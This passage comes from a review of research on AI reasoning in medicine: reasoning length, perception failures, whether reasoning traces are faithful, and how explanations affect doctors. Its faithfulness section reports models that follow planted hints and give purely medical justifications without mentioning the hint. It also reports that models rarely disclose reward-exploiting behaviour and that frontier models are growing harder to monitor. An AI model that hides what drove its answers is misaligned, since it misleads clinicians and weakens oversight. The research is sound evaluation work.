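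An alternative explanation is that hard questions cause both the length and the errors, as with the doctors' slow answers in the Canadian licensing study. Suppose a model answers 80 easy questions and 20 hard ones. At low effort, it gets 76 of the easy ones and 8 of the hard ones right. At high effort, it writes 400 tokens on each easy question and 1,600 on each hard one. It now gets 12 of the hard ones right and does no better or worse on the easy ones, so its total rises from 84 to 88. But the traces behind its wrong answers average 1,200 tokens, compared with about 560 for its right answers. Someone who saw only the high-effort traces might conclude that the model was thinking too much, even though the extra thinking had corrected four answers.

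Warner and colleagues found this combination in real models. Both gpt-oss models used more tokens on questions they got wrong, but raising their reasoning effort improved their scores overall. The researchers therefore warn against inferring from the longer traces that more thinking leads to more wrong answers. They think a model reasons longer when a question is hard or when it lacks the knowledge to answer.

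Difficulty may not fully explain why wrong answers have longer reasoning traces, because Wang found this pattern even within a single problem. But the extra length may not have caused the errors. A model that makes an early mistake may write more because the facts no longer fit its reasoning.

Several of DeepSeek R1's seven errors look like gaps in knowledge. It misstated the maximum rate of the enzyme hexokinase as high, when it is low. It overestimated how far a baby's age rules out indomethacin, a drug that can close an abnormal vessel near the heart. In a third case, it correctly identified a blocked artery in a patient's leg but chose surgery and skipped the blood thinner that should come first. Moëll and colleagues suggest that long reasoning may be a sign of uncertainty or of an attempt to justify a wrong conclusion.

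A long trace could still be a useful warning that an answer needs checking, whatever caused the length. But the 5,000-character threshold is a weak basis for that warning, because the researchers chose it after seeing the results and based it on seven errors by one model from early 2025. They also did not test R1 with its reasoning limited to 5,000 characters, so the study does not show that shorter reasoning would have corrected any of those errors.

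## Does longer reasoning help with records, images and new information?

In a hospital, unlike in an exam question, the facts may be scattered through abbreviated notes, visible only in an image, or still missing when the doctor forms a first impression. The task-fitting view predicts that longer reasoning will help little with simple extraction from records, and will help little or do some harm with images. Its effect when new facts arrive is less clear, although the reflection view predicts that a model that reconsiders its answer should cope better with them.

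### Patient records

*Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest test on clinical text. It covers 95 models and 87 tasks in nine languages, using hospital notes, case reports and online consultations. Each model did every task twice, once when told to give only the answer and once when told to work step by step first.

Step-by-step prompting lowered the average score of 82 of 95 models, all of which date from 2025 or earlier. The other 13 improved, ten of them by less than one point out of 100. The strongest models also lost points, but fewer than the weakest. Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 44.8 to 43.3 and GPT-4o from 44.2 to 40.7.

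The eight types of task include classifying a text (for example, by the disease it describes), extracting details such as symptoms, assigning billing codes, answering questions and writing summaries. The task-fitting view predicts that extraction suffered more than diagnosis, but the count of 82 doesn't test this because it is based on averages over all the tasks.

Some of the loss may come from how answers are scored and formatted rather than from poorer understanding. In extraction tasks, a model gets credit for an item only if every detail is right. For questions and summaries, the score measures how many words and phrases the reply shares with a reference answer. A model that reasons first and then words its answer more freely could lose marks on both kinds of task. Wu and colleagues also left models out of one analysis if fewer than 90% of their step-by-step replies contained a valid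 answer, so badly formatted answers may explain part of the drop.

Reasoning that developers have trained into a model had the opposite effect. The study included the Qwen3 models with their reasoning mode on and off, and its appendix gives the scores:

| Model | Mode off, answer only | Mode off, step by step | Mode on, answer only | Mode on, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 33.9 | 33.3 | 40.0 | 37.1 |
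| Qwen3-14B | 36.8 | 34.6 | 40.2 | 37.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 39.3 | 32.8 | 41.0 | 34.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 39.2 | 38.0 | 41.6 | 40.1 |

With the answer-only prompt, turning on the reasoning mode raised the scores of all eight Qwen3 models in the study by roughly 2 to 6 points. The 8B model with reasoning did about as well as the 235B model without it, which is nearly 30 times larger. Adding the step-by-step instruction to the reasoning mode lowered the scores of all four models in the table. The paper's title is a fair description of the step-by-step prompt, but the data suggest that trained reasoning helps with clinical text. These scores are averages over all the tasks, so simple extraction could still be an exception.

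Solved examples helped far more than either kind of reasoning. In *BRIDGE*, the paper that introduced the 87 tasks, Wu, Gu and colleagues (2025) gave each model five randomly chosen examples, and 91 of the 95 models improved. Gemini 1.5 Pro rose from 43.8 to 55.5, the highest score in the study. Much of the difficulty was probably in knowing what a task required, such as which labels to use and how much detail to extract, and a model cannot work that out by thinking longer about the patient.

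### What went wrong in the longer answers

To see why step-by-step prompting failed, Wu and colleagues sorted the replies of four models into ten groups by length and compared each reply with the direct answer to the same question. The loss grew with reply length, and for GPT-4o it rose from about 5% for the shortest replies to about 15% for the longest.

This comparison controls for difficulty better than the studies of long reasoning traces did, but on hard questions, step-by-step answers may still have more chances to go wrong than direct answers. The percentages also exaggerate the trend a little, because scores were lower on the questions that drew long replies, and the same loss in points is a larger percentage of a lower score. For example, a loss of two points is 4% of a score of 50 but 5% of a score of 40.

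The researchers also used software to pick out the medical concepts in each record and in the model's reasoning about it. For example, if a note mentions diabetes, a foot ulcer, fever and metformin, reasoning that discusses only diabetes and kidney failure covers a quarter of the note's concepts and adds one that the note doesn't mention. Replies that kept closer to the record's concepts were more accurate and lost less accuracy relative to direct answers. Wrong replies contained more numbers, units and abbreviations that the model had introduced, such as "plt" for platelet count.

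Finally, OpenAI's o3 checked the models' reasoning on three hard tasks, one on predicting death and two on diagnosis. It found false or unsupported claims in 7.7% of GPT-4o's replies and in 23–28% of the other three models' replies. Me-LLaMA, a medical model trained mainly on question answering, also left out important facts in 88% of its replies. A clinician who reviewed a sample found cases where a model had treated a patient's past condition as current. That mistake is easy to make with a long record, and a model that writes it down may base the rest of its answer on it. However, o3 checked only the step-by-step replies, so these figures don't show that direct answers contained fewer such mistakes.

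### Medical images

*Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues, August 2025) tested five AI models on 50 difficult radiology cases. Each case was an X-ray, CT or MRI image without patient history, and the model had to name a single diagnosis. An exact answer scored one point and a partly correct one half a point. Four board-certified radiologists averaged 83% and four trainees 45%. GPT-5, used through its ordinary web interface, scored highest among the models at 30%.

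The researchers then ran GPT-5 at three levels of reasoning effort. It scored 25% at low effort, 25% at medium and 26% at high, while its mean response time rose from 10.5 seconds to 28.8 and then 65.6. The one-point gain amounts to one extra half-mark. In this test, an extra 55 seconds per image brought almost no improvement, though fifty cases are too few to rule out a modest benefit.

GPT-5 was not run without reasoning, so the result shows that more reasoning barely helped but doesn't show whether some reasoning was better than none. On examination questions, most of the benefit seemed to come from the first few hundred tokens, so GPT-5 may already have gained whatever it could at low effort.

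### Did the models fail to see or fail to reason?

Both kinds of failure appear in GPT-5's reasoning traces. One patient had a ureterocele, a ballooning of the tube from the kidney where it enters the bladder. GPT-5 missed it, reported cysts in kidneys that looked normal, and diagnosed polycystic kidney disease. Even sound reasoning could not have reached the right diagnosis from those findings. On a chest X-ray, GPT-5 correctly described overinflated lungs but then called the image normal. It should have caught this error by rechecking its own findings. Datta and colleagues emphasize failures of perception more, especially missed findings, but they do not give counts for each type.

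Giving a model the information it should have seen in the image is a better way to separate the two. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Better Eyes, Better Thoughts*, first compared direct and step-by-step answers from seven models on five sets of medical image questions. Step-by-step prompting did worse in 34 of the 35 comparisons. The average score of Gemini 3 Flash, the strongest general model in the test, fell from 72.1% to 67.0%. On one set of questions, they then gave four models a box marking the relevant part of the image and a description of the image from an expert-level AI model.

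| Model | Direct, % correct | Step by step, % correct | Direct with help, % correct | Step by step with help, % correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 71.9 | 66.2 | 84.4 | 84.5 |
| InternVL3-8B | 74.0 | 68.7 | 85.1 | 85.3 |
| Lingshu-7B | 82.0 | 75.8 | 85.6 | 85.8 |
| Hulu-Med-7B | 87.4 | 63.2 | 88.5 | 77.9 |

The help closed the gap for three of the four models, which is good evidence that poor perception caused much of the loss. The paper also says that it let step-by-step reasoning "recover its advantage", but that advantage was at most 0.2 points. A more natural reading is that once the models knew what the image showed, they had little left to work out. (Some descriptions may have come close to giving the answer away.)

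Direct answers also held up better when the researchers blurred the images or replaced them with black ones. A model that can answer correctly without seeing the image must be relying on the wording of the question, so part of the direct answers' lead in the main comparison may come from good guessing. Hospitals should not want that from software that reads scans.

Results from *ABRA* (2026), a test in which ten models operated a radiology viewer, also suggest that perception is the main limit. The models scored between 0.69 and 1.00 for marking findings on the images when the researchers supplied the true findings, but only between 0.00 and 0.25 when they had to find them unaided. Marking supplied findings is close to copying, so the high scores show that the models could use the viewer but provide little evidence about their medical reasoning.

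### Adjusting to new information

Doctors often form a hypothesis and then learn something that may or may not bear on it. Medical schools test this skill with script concordance testing, a format that *Teaching Clinical Reasoning in Health Care Professions Learners* describes. Each item presents a short case, a hypothesis and a new piece of information, and the test-taker rates how the information affects the hypothesis. An item might look like this:

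- **Case:** A 48-year-old man has a sudden attack of breathlessness and wheezing.
- **Hypothesis:** He has a pulmonary embolism.
- **New information:** He took a nine-hour flight last week.
- **Rating:** The hypothesis becomes much less likely (−2), less likely (−1), neither (0), more likely (+1) or much more likely (+2).

Experts disagree about how much such facts matter, so there is no single correct answer, and examiners compare the rating with those of an expert panel. Suppose that six of ten experts choose +1, three choose +2 and one chooses 0. Each answer usually earns the number of experts who chose it divided by the number who chose the most popular one, so +1 scores 1, +2 scores 0.5, 0 scores about 0.17, and the negative ratings score nothing. A model that gives the flight too much weight and chooses +2 therefore loses half the mark, even though it moved in the right direction.

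The preprint *Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?* (McCoy et al., 2025) presents a benchmark of 750 such questions from ten medical datasets and compares AI models with 1,070 students, 193 residents and 300 senior physicians. GPT-4o scored highest of the models, at 63.6%. The reasoning model o1-preview scored 58.5%, although it usually did better than GPT-4o on medical tests. The models matched or beat students on several of the datasets but did worse than senior residents and senior physicians.

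The preprint alone makes reasoning look harmful, but the published version tested ten models and had mixed results. PcMED Project's *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?* reports that o3, a later reasoning model from OpenAI, came first with 67.8%, ahead of GPT-4o at 63.9%. Three other reasoning models did worse than GPT-4o: o1-preview (58.2%), DeepSeek R1 (55.5%) and a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro (52.1%). Since reasoning models scored both above and below GPT-4o, something other than reasoning must account for much of the difference. The comparison did not test any single model with more and less reasoning.

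The models, especially those trained to reason, chose the extreme ratings too often and failed to recognise when new information should change nothing. One possible reason, which McCoy and colleagues did not test, is that a model that has to write about a new fact can nearly always produce a reason why it matters. For example, if the breathless man turned out to own a cat, a model might write a paragraph on allergies and revise its estimate of the chance of embolism, when most doctors would leave theirs unchanged.

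### Escaping a familiar wrong answer

*Advances in LLM Reasoning Enable Flexibility in Clinical Problem-Solving* (Shidara, Prem and colleagues, January 2026) reports more encouraging results. The study used 100 multiple-choice questions designed to trigger a familiar response that is wrong in the case at hand. In one, a patient on blood thinners is less alert than usual, which would normally call for an urgent brain scan to look for bleeding. But this patient has anencephaly, which the question treats as having no brain, so a brain bleed is impossible and the right choice is to gather more information. In another, someone has measured a patient's blood pressure on the forehead. The older model o1 accepted the forehead as a place to measure it, while GPT-5.1 identified the reading as meaningless.

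Claude Opus 4.1 did best, with 75%, and five physicians averaged 66%. On the 20 questions that most of the physicians got wrong, Claude was reliably right on 55% and reliably wrong on 25%. Models without reasoning training did poorly. The physicians had two hours for all 100 questions, or 72 seconds each. Because there were only five of them, the true average for physicians could plausibly be between 55% and 75%. It is safer to conclude that the best models matched doctors on this test than that they beat them.

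The study does not isolate the effect of reasoning either, since it ran every reasoning model at its highest effort and compared them with different models. It also doesn't contradict the script concordance results, because the two tests measure different abilities. In the anencephaly question, one fact rules out the tempting answer, and a model that works through the implications will find that fact. On a script concordance item, the model has to judge how much a fact matters, and more steps of logic don't necessarily help.

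Claude Opus 4.1 was also tested on Radiology's Last Exam, where it scored 1%. The model could reason past traps that caught most physicians, but it was almost useless at naming what was in an image. Its low score therefore probably reflects weak perception or a lack of visual knowledge rather than poor reasoning.

### Which failures newer models have overcome

Accuracy on images has improved quickly. Three months after testing GPT-5, Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues (2025), in *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*, tested Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro on the same 50 cases. It scored 51% through the web interface and averaged 57% over three runs at a high reasoning setting, while trainees scored 45%. In a case of appendicitis, GPT-5 had alternated between two other bowel conditions. Gemini located the appendix, described its swollen wall and the inflamed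 fat around it, and made the right diagnosis. Better perception seems more likely than longer reasoning to explain the improvement, since GPT-5 had gained almost nothing from more reasoning effort, but the researchers did not test Gemini at a lower setting.

Overconfidence has been a more lasting problem. In a second version of the exam, with 200 cases and 16 models, test-takers rate their confidence and may answer "I don't know". A confident correct answer earns full points, a confident wrong one loses as many, and "I don't know" loses none. The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong* reports that Gemini 3 Pro came close to the radiologists on accuracy alone. When the scoring included confidence, radiologists scored 988.7 out of 2,000 and the best model, Claude Fable 5, scored 758. Several models would have scored much higher if they had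 answered "I don't know" more often.

Newer models also still have trouble before they have all the facts. *LLMs struggle with clinical reasoning, despite strong final answers* (epocrates, 2026) summarises a study in which 21 models did relatively well on final diagnoses but poorly on differential diagnosis. *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities*, a statement from Mass General Brigham, the hospital group behind the study, adds that the weakness appears when information is lacking. The familiar traps in the January 2026 study are therefore the clearest case of a failure that the best models have largely overcome, at least when a single written fact is enough to expose the trap.

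Training may determine whether reasoning helps with incomplete information. The *KMed-31B Technical Report* (November 2026) compares versions of a medical model with and without reasoning on HealthBench, which grades replies in simulated health consultations. In KMed's general-purpose base model, Gemma 4 31B, reasoning raised the score on the hardest conversations by only 0.85 points. After medical training, which included practice in clinical inquiry, the gap was 9.61 points. The developers trained the two versions separately, so this gap reflects differences in training as well as the reasoning itself. The same training changed the reasoning version's scores on four multiple-choice tests by less than 0.3 points, so a hospital that relied only on these tests would have missed the improvement.

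## Does the displayed reasoning show how the answer was reached?

Radiology's Last Exam uses GPT-5's reasoning traces to judge whether the model failed to see a finding or failed to reason about it. This method assumes that a trace records what led to the answer. A doctor who reads a trace before deciding whether to trust a diagnosis makes the same assumption, and experiments suggest that it is often unsafe.

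### Plausible, correct and faithful

A trace is plausible if a clinician finds it convincing, and medically correct if its facts and inferences are right. It can easily be both without being faithful to what determined the answer.

*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) reproduces an exam question about a six-month-old boy with repeated bacterial infections, light skin and silver hair. Some of his white blood cells contain large bubbles with microbes inside. The answer is Chediak-Higashi syndrome, a rare inherited immune disorder. Suppose a model picks a different immune disorder, but switches to Chediak-Higashi when someone adds a line saying that option A is correct. In its trace, the model cites the silver hair, light skin and bubbles, but not the added line. An immunologist would find no errors in the trace, but it is unfaithful because it omits the hint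 that decided the answer. A wrong hint might have decided it just as easily. In a hospital, the hint could be a remark in a referral letter or a diagnosis that someone copied into the record years ago.

Experts who grade the displayed reasoning cannot measure its faithfulness, meaning whether it shows how the model reached its answer. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), a review of grading schemes, calls faithfulness "the clearest gap" in those schemes and recommends experiments in which researchers change something and see what happens to the answer.

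### Planting a hint

In one experiment, researchers ask a model a question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong option. They keep only the cases in which the model switches to the hinted option, because the hint very probably caused the switch. They then check whether the displayed reasoning mentions the hint.

Chen and colleagues ran the best-known version of this test in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), using six kinds of hint in general-knowledge and science questions. Young's *Lie to Me* (2026) reports their results. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Traces that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so a long trace isn't necessarily complete. Chen and colleagues also found that when reinforcement learning made models exploit hints more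 often, the models disclosed this in their traces less than 2% of the time.

Both of those models date from early 2025. Young repeated the test on 12 open models, some of them from early 2026, and found disclosure rates between 39.7% (ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash) and 89.9% (DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale). Better models don't explain the whole increase, because DeepSeek-R1 itself scored 74.8% in Young's version. Young's hints were more explicit, and the standard for counting a disclosure was probably looser. But within Young's test, newer models disclosed hints more often than older ones from the same family, by 15 percentage points for DeepSeek and 12 for Qwen, which is better evidence of some improvement. Larger models were not clearly more faithful than smaller ones.

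The rate of disclosure in the traces varied widely with the type of hint: 79.4% for a stolen answer key, 53.9% for a Stanford professor's opinion, and only 35.5% for a claim about the model's own earlier answer. The last two most resemble hospital practice, where a record often contains a senior doctor's view or a previous diagnosis. Under a looser scoring method, which began by searching for phrases such as "professor believes", the rate for the professor's opinion was 97.3%. Presumably many traces mentioned the professor but gave other reasons for the answer.

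Afolabi and colleagues ran the test on 100 medical exam questions with three leading models of 2025.

| Model | Correct without a hint | Followed a wrong hint | Mentioned the wrong hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92% | 74% | Almost never |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 86% | 80% | 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 89% | 85% | Almost never |

The hint stated outright which option was correct, and models learn in training to trust what users tell them. A subtler cue, in which the correct answer to every worked example was option B, had almost no effect. It is more troubling that two of the models followed the outright hint so often and then gave purely medical reasons. However, the researchers could examine only the explanations in the models' replies, and the hidden reasoning traces may have mentioned the hint more often.

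Models also give unfaithful reasoning when nobody has planted a hint. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) describes models that give the same answer to logically contradictory questions and support it with different reasoning for each. A clinical equivalent would be answering yes to both "Is drug A safer than drug B?" and "Is drug B safer than drug A?" Models trained to reason were generally more faithful than others, but not entirely faithful.

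### Altering the trace or the case

Researchers can also cut or change the trace and see whether the answer changes. In *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models this way on four sets of medical questions. Most of the models were small or old, and the strongest were GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5. The researchers deleted steps, cut traces in half or swapped a decisive word, then had the model continue from the altered text. For 11 of the 14 models, accuracy changed by at most 1.6 percentage points.

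That result is weaker evidence than it seems, because the model could see the question throughout and may have solved the problem again. Accuracy can also stay level while some answers change from wrong to right and others from right to wrong. The nine ordinary open models in the study were typically no more accurate when they reasoned step by step than when they answered directly, so their traces added little to accuracy in the first place. Where reasoning does raise scores, as it did for OpenAI's gpt-oss models on medical benchmarks, the extra text must affect some answers, though not necessarily through the reasons stated in it.

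Xu and colleagues also edited the questions. In one that asked which drug prevents acute mountain sickness, they changed "acute" to "chronic". The trace from Llama-3.1-8B still discussed the acute illness, and the model chose the same drug. Other edits changed a fever to no fever, or changed the patient's age or sex. For 72.9% of such edits across the 11 open models, the trace did not mention the change and the answer stayed the same.

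Keeping the answer was usually reasonable. Two clinicians reviewed 197 edited questions and found the original answer still defensible in 98.5% of them. The traces' failure to mention the missing fever is more worrying, because a doctor could not tell from them whether the model had considered and dismissed it or had never taken it into account.

In a similar test, Afolabi and colleagues blacked out the findings that a model's explanation relied on, one at a time, and asked the question again. Only about 10% of these deletions changed the answer, which they interpret as a sign that models often justify their answers after the fact. But medical cases contain overlapping clues. Without the silver hair, the boy still has light skin, repeated infections and the bubbles in his white cells, and a good doctor would make the same diagnosis.

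They also report that deletions corrected wrong answers at a higher rate than they spoiled right ones. But each model had only 8 to 14 wrong answers to correct, so the deletions spoiled more answers than they corrected, and overall accuracy fell by 1 to 5 points.

In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. The Chinese news site ifeng gives the example of GPT-6 Astra, which solved maths problems that would take strong competition students about 40 minutes, compared with about six minutes for the problems earlier models solved. If the same is true of diagnosis, the strongest models may depend less on their reasoning traces than the models in these experiments did.

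### Confidence in the AMIE traces

A doctor may care more about how far to trust an answer than about what produced it. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) examined whether reasoning traces from real consultations could help doctors judge that. They tested AMIE, a Google system that interviews patients by text chat, with 100 patients who had urgent care appointments at a Boston clinic in 2025. AMIE ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro for the first 50 conversations and on the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash for the rest. During each conversation, it kept a hidden reasoning trace and a working differential with a probability for each diagnosis.

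The researchers looked at two measures. Confidence was the probability that AMIE gave to its leading diagnosis. Entropy describes how widely the probabilities are spread:

entropy = −Σ p log₂ p

Here p is the probability of each diagnosis, and the sum runs over the whole list. If AMIE gives four diseases 25% each, the entropy is 2 bits. If it later gives one of them 85% and the others 5% each, the entropy falls to about 0.85 bits, whether or not the leading diagnosis is correct.

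AMIE's leading diagnosis matched the final one in 55 of the 98 patients who also saw a doctor. In those 55 conversations, its differential was more accurate from the first turn than in the other 43, and it improved as AMIE asked more questions. In the rest, accuracy ended roughly where it began. Confidence rose and entropy fell in both groups, and neither measure was associated with accuracy, so a doctor who saw AMIE's confidence rise would have learned little about whether its diagnosis was right.

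In 33 of those 43 conversations, the right diagnosis, or something very close, was further down the list, so "wrong" is too harsh for some of them. The reference diagnoses were also imperfect, since more than half came from a clinician's judgement with no confirming test. These results concern calibration, which is separate from faithfulness, because a trace could accurately show the probabilities behind an answer even if those probabilities were badly wrong.

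The clinic's doctors received a transcript and summary of the conversation, but not the traces. Brodeur and colleagues say they withheld the traces largely because they were too long for doctors to review before seeing patients. This is plausible, since in 16 of the 60 surveys that doctors completed, they had not had a chance to review even the transcript or summary. Brodeur and colleagues also infer from the confidence results that giving doctors the traces would be unlikely to improve their diagnoses, but no doctor in the study used a trace, so the study did not test this prediction.

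### What a summary can change

Because traces are long, many products show a summary instead, which adds another step at which the content can change. Suppose a trace about the breathless man with suspected asthma notes that a swollen leg would point to embolism, but that nobody recorded an examination of his legs. A summary might shorten this to "no leg swelling". The doctor would then believe that the man's legs had been examined and found normal, even if the trace was faithful.

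The closest evidence comes from Young's comparison of traces with the answers that followed them. A keyword search found a mention of the hint in about 87.5% of traces but only 28.6% of answers. For gpt-oss-120b, the figures were 93% and zero. These answers were not written as summaries, and nobody had asked the models to report what influenced them, so a summary written for that purpose might mention the hint more often. But the comparison shows that an important influence can appear in the trace and be entirely missing from the text a user reads.

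Brodeur and colleagues provide a small test of whether AI rewriting preserves content. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro put AMIE's and the doctors' diagnoses and plans into a common format, so that graders could not tell which was which, and told it not to add or remove anything. Reviewers checked 30 rewritten outputs from each source. They flagged one clinically significant addition and two clinically significant changes in AMIE's outputs, and none in the doctors'. These were short texts, and condensing a reasoning trace of several pages leaves more room for such errors.

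### Checking the claims instead

An unfaithful trace can still be useful if a doctor can check each of its claims against the patient's record. Xu and colleagues call a trace "decorative" if it does not drive the answer. They note that this is a weaker charge than unfaithfulness, which requires the trace to misdescribe what drove the answer, and they allow that a decorative trace may still help a reader audit the answer. In the case of the boy with silver hair, a doctor can look at his hair and the blood sample. If the findings are there and they point to Chediak-Higashi syndrome, the diagnosis is well supported, however the model arrived at it.

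Some formats make this kind of checking easier. Zhan, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *From Answers to Arguments*, trained small models to list the evidence in the case, rank the possible diagnoses with brief rebuttals, connect the evidence to a diagnosis through physiology, and state how certain the conclusion is. This format resembles the sheet that students fill in for deliberate reflection, and it lets a doctor review the basis for a diagnosis, which regulators also care about. Merely asking a model without this training to use the format hardly improved its diagnoses, so the format's value would have to come from how readers use it. Qwen2.5-7B scored 26.3 out of 100 with the format and 25.7 with ordinary step-by-step reasoning.

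Checking has a serious limit, though, because it covers only what the trace includes. Zhan and colleagues describe a patient with a fever and a raised white cell count. A model might suggest a bacterial infection and antibiotics. Both findings are in the record, and the conclusion seems to follow. But the patient also has rising lactate and borderline low blood pressure, which are signs of sepsis and call for urgent treatment. If the trace omits these signs, a doctor could confirm every claim in it and still miss the emergency.

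The same check misses a planted hint. If a wrong diagnosis in an old letter has influenced the model, its trace may list true findings that fit that diagnosis, and each one will match the record. To catch the error, the doctor has to look for findings the trace leaves out, especially those that count against the diagnosis, which takes much of the time the software was supposed to save.

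## Does showing the reasoning help clinicians judge the answer?

Many doctors won't have time to check a reasoning trace that thoroughly, so its value depends on how they use it. If it only makes answers more convincing, it helps when the model is right and does harm when the model is wrong. It works as a safeguard only if doctors who see it reject more of the wrong answers and still accept the right ones.

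### How much harm wrong advice does

Qazi and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, ran a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six vignettes and could consult GPT-4o's recommendations alongside the usual medical resources. The researchers gave half the physicians unaltered recommendations and gave the other half recommendations with errors planted in three of the six vignettes. Physicians with the unaltered advice scored an average of 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those with the flawed advice.

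These averages understate the effect on the three cases where the advice contained errors. If both groups did equally well on the other three cases, the physicians given flawed advice must have scored about 62% on the cases with errors, a loss of 23 points. Only about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's summary of the trial, so the loss was probably larger among those who read the wrong advice.

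No group worked without AI, so the trial doesn't show whether flawed advice was worse than no advice. The planted errors were also far more common than a hospital would tolerate. If a model were wrong on one case in ten and doctors reacted in the same way, their average score would fall by only about two points. (They might react worse, since people who rarely meet an error have less reason to look for one.)

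Experience gives some protection. Sánchez describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating of how suspicious it looked. The suggestions were right for the first ten images, to build trust, and wrong for 12 of the remaining 40. Inexperienced readers rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82% and 46%. The radiologists believed that the ratings came from a new AI product, but the researchers had made them up, so the experiment measured trust in supposed AI advice.

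Doctors may agree with an AI's wrong answer because of automation bias or because the case itself misled them. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, could separate these causes because their GPT-4o-based assistant produced suggestions in every consultation but displayed them in only some. Thirteen Spanish family doctors interviewed simulated patients in 260 voice consultations. When the assistant's suggestion was wrong, doctors gave the same wrong diagnosis 55.8% of the time if they could see it and 38.8% of the time if they couldn't. The 17-point difference estimates the assistant's influence much better than the 55.8% does, but it was not statistically significant.

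The assistant still helped on balance. With it, doctors included the right diagnosis among their top three in 74.6% of consultations, compared with 62.3% without it. The doctors without it could not look anything up, which probably exaggerates the benefit. One of the researchers also works for the company that makes the assistant.

There is less evidence from real clinics. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, researchers tried to tell from physicians' notes which physicians had received a chatbot's report, and did little better than guessing. They regard this as compelling evidence that physicians did not adopt the chatbot's assessments directly. The result does count against wholesale copying, but such an analysis would not detect a physician who accepted one bad suggestion in fifty.

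### Radiologists with step-by-step explanations

The strongest result in favour of showing reasoning comes from *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026). The researchers randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to work without AI or with one of three kinds of output from GPT-4, which newer models have long since surpassed. Each radiologist typed in their own diagnosis for 20 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, for a total of 2,020 assessments. Each case had a short description and at least one CT or MRI image.

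| What the radiologist saw | Model's answers correct | Radiologists' gain over no AI | Followed the model when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, with little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 points (not significant) | 25.0–30.6% |
| Five ranked diagnoses, each with a short justification | 65% (first on the list) | 2.5 points (not significant) | 63.3–80.0% |
| Step-by-step explanation leading to one diagnosis | 80% | 12.2 points | 30.4% |

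(The ranges in the last column depend on whether the text that came with the wrong diagnosis was itself right or wrong.)

Radiologists who saw step-by-step explanations performed best, and scored 7.2 points higher than those who saw a single diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists identify and correct the model's errors.

The last column gives that conclusion little support. Radiologists followed wrong advice less often with a step-by-step explanation than with a ranked list, but about as often as with a plain answer. These percentages also rest on very few cases. Of the 20 cases, GPT-4 got four wrong when it reasoned step by step, five when it gave a plain answer and seven when it gave a list.

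Radiologists also seem to have paid limited attention to whether the steps were sound. When the step-by-step diagnosis was right, they followed it 90.8% of the time if the explanation was also right and 94.0% of the time if it contained errors. If they had been using the reasoning to judge the answer, the errors should have made them more doubtful. They did agree less often when there were errors in the other two formats, so they weren't ignoring the text altogether.

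Telling GPT-4 to reason step by step changed its answers as well as what the radiologists read. It got 16 of the 20 cases right with that prompt and 15 with the plain one. One extra correct answer can raise a group's average by at most five points, so it could account for much of the 7.2-point advantage but not all of it. The list put the right diagnosis first in only 13 cases, and that three-case difference could account for the whole 9.7-point gap between lists and step-by-step explanations. GPT-4 alone also outscored every group of radiologists, so anything that made them agree with it more often would have tended to raise their scores, whether or not they had judged its reasoning well.

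Spitzer and colleagues tried to address this problem in two ways. First, they adjusted for whether the model's diagnosis and explanation were right. Radiologists' odds of a correct diagnosis were still about 1.7 times as high with step-by-step explanations as with plain answers. Second, they looked only at cases where all three outputs were equally right or equally wrong. In these cases, radiologists scored 94.0% with step-by-step explanations, 95.8% with lists, 89.6% with plain answers and 77.6% without AI, and the explanations had no significant effect.

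That second check is fairer in principle but very weak. The percentages and group sizes fit just eight cases. Radiologists with AI did so well on them that GPT-4 was probably right on nearly all of them, so the check provides little evidence about whether explanations help anyone catch an error. After another analysis adjusted for the radiologists' backgrounds, the advantage of step-by-step output over a plain answer was no longer statistically significant. The trial is therefore good evidence that radiologists did better with GPT-4's step-by-step output than without AI, but much weaker evidence that they did so by judging its reasoning.

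The result for ranked lists may matter more to designers, because a differential diagnosis is the obvious output for a clinical product. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five diseases gives an illusion of completeness, so doctors choose among them and stop looking for others. Mamede and Schmidt objected to listing diagnoses before reflection for a similar reason. But GPT-4 made different mistakes in different formats, and the wrong diagnoses at the top of its lists may just have been more plausible than its wrong answers in other formats.

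### The same explanation for doctors and lay people

An explanation may help readers only if they can test it, and may mislead them otherwise. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* with 623 lay people and 153 primary care physicians. *Nature Medicine* published the final version on 4 August 2026, according to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*.

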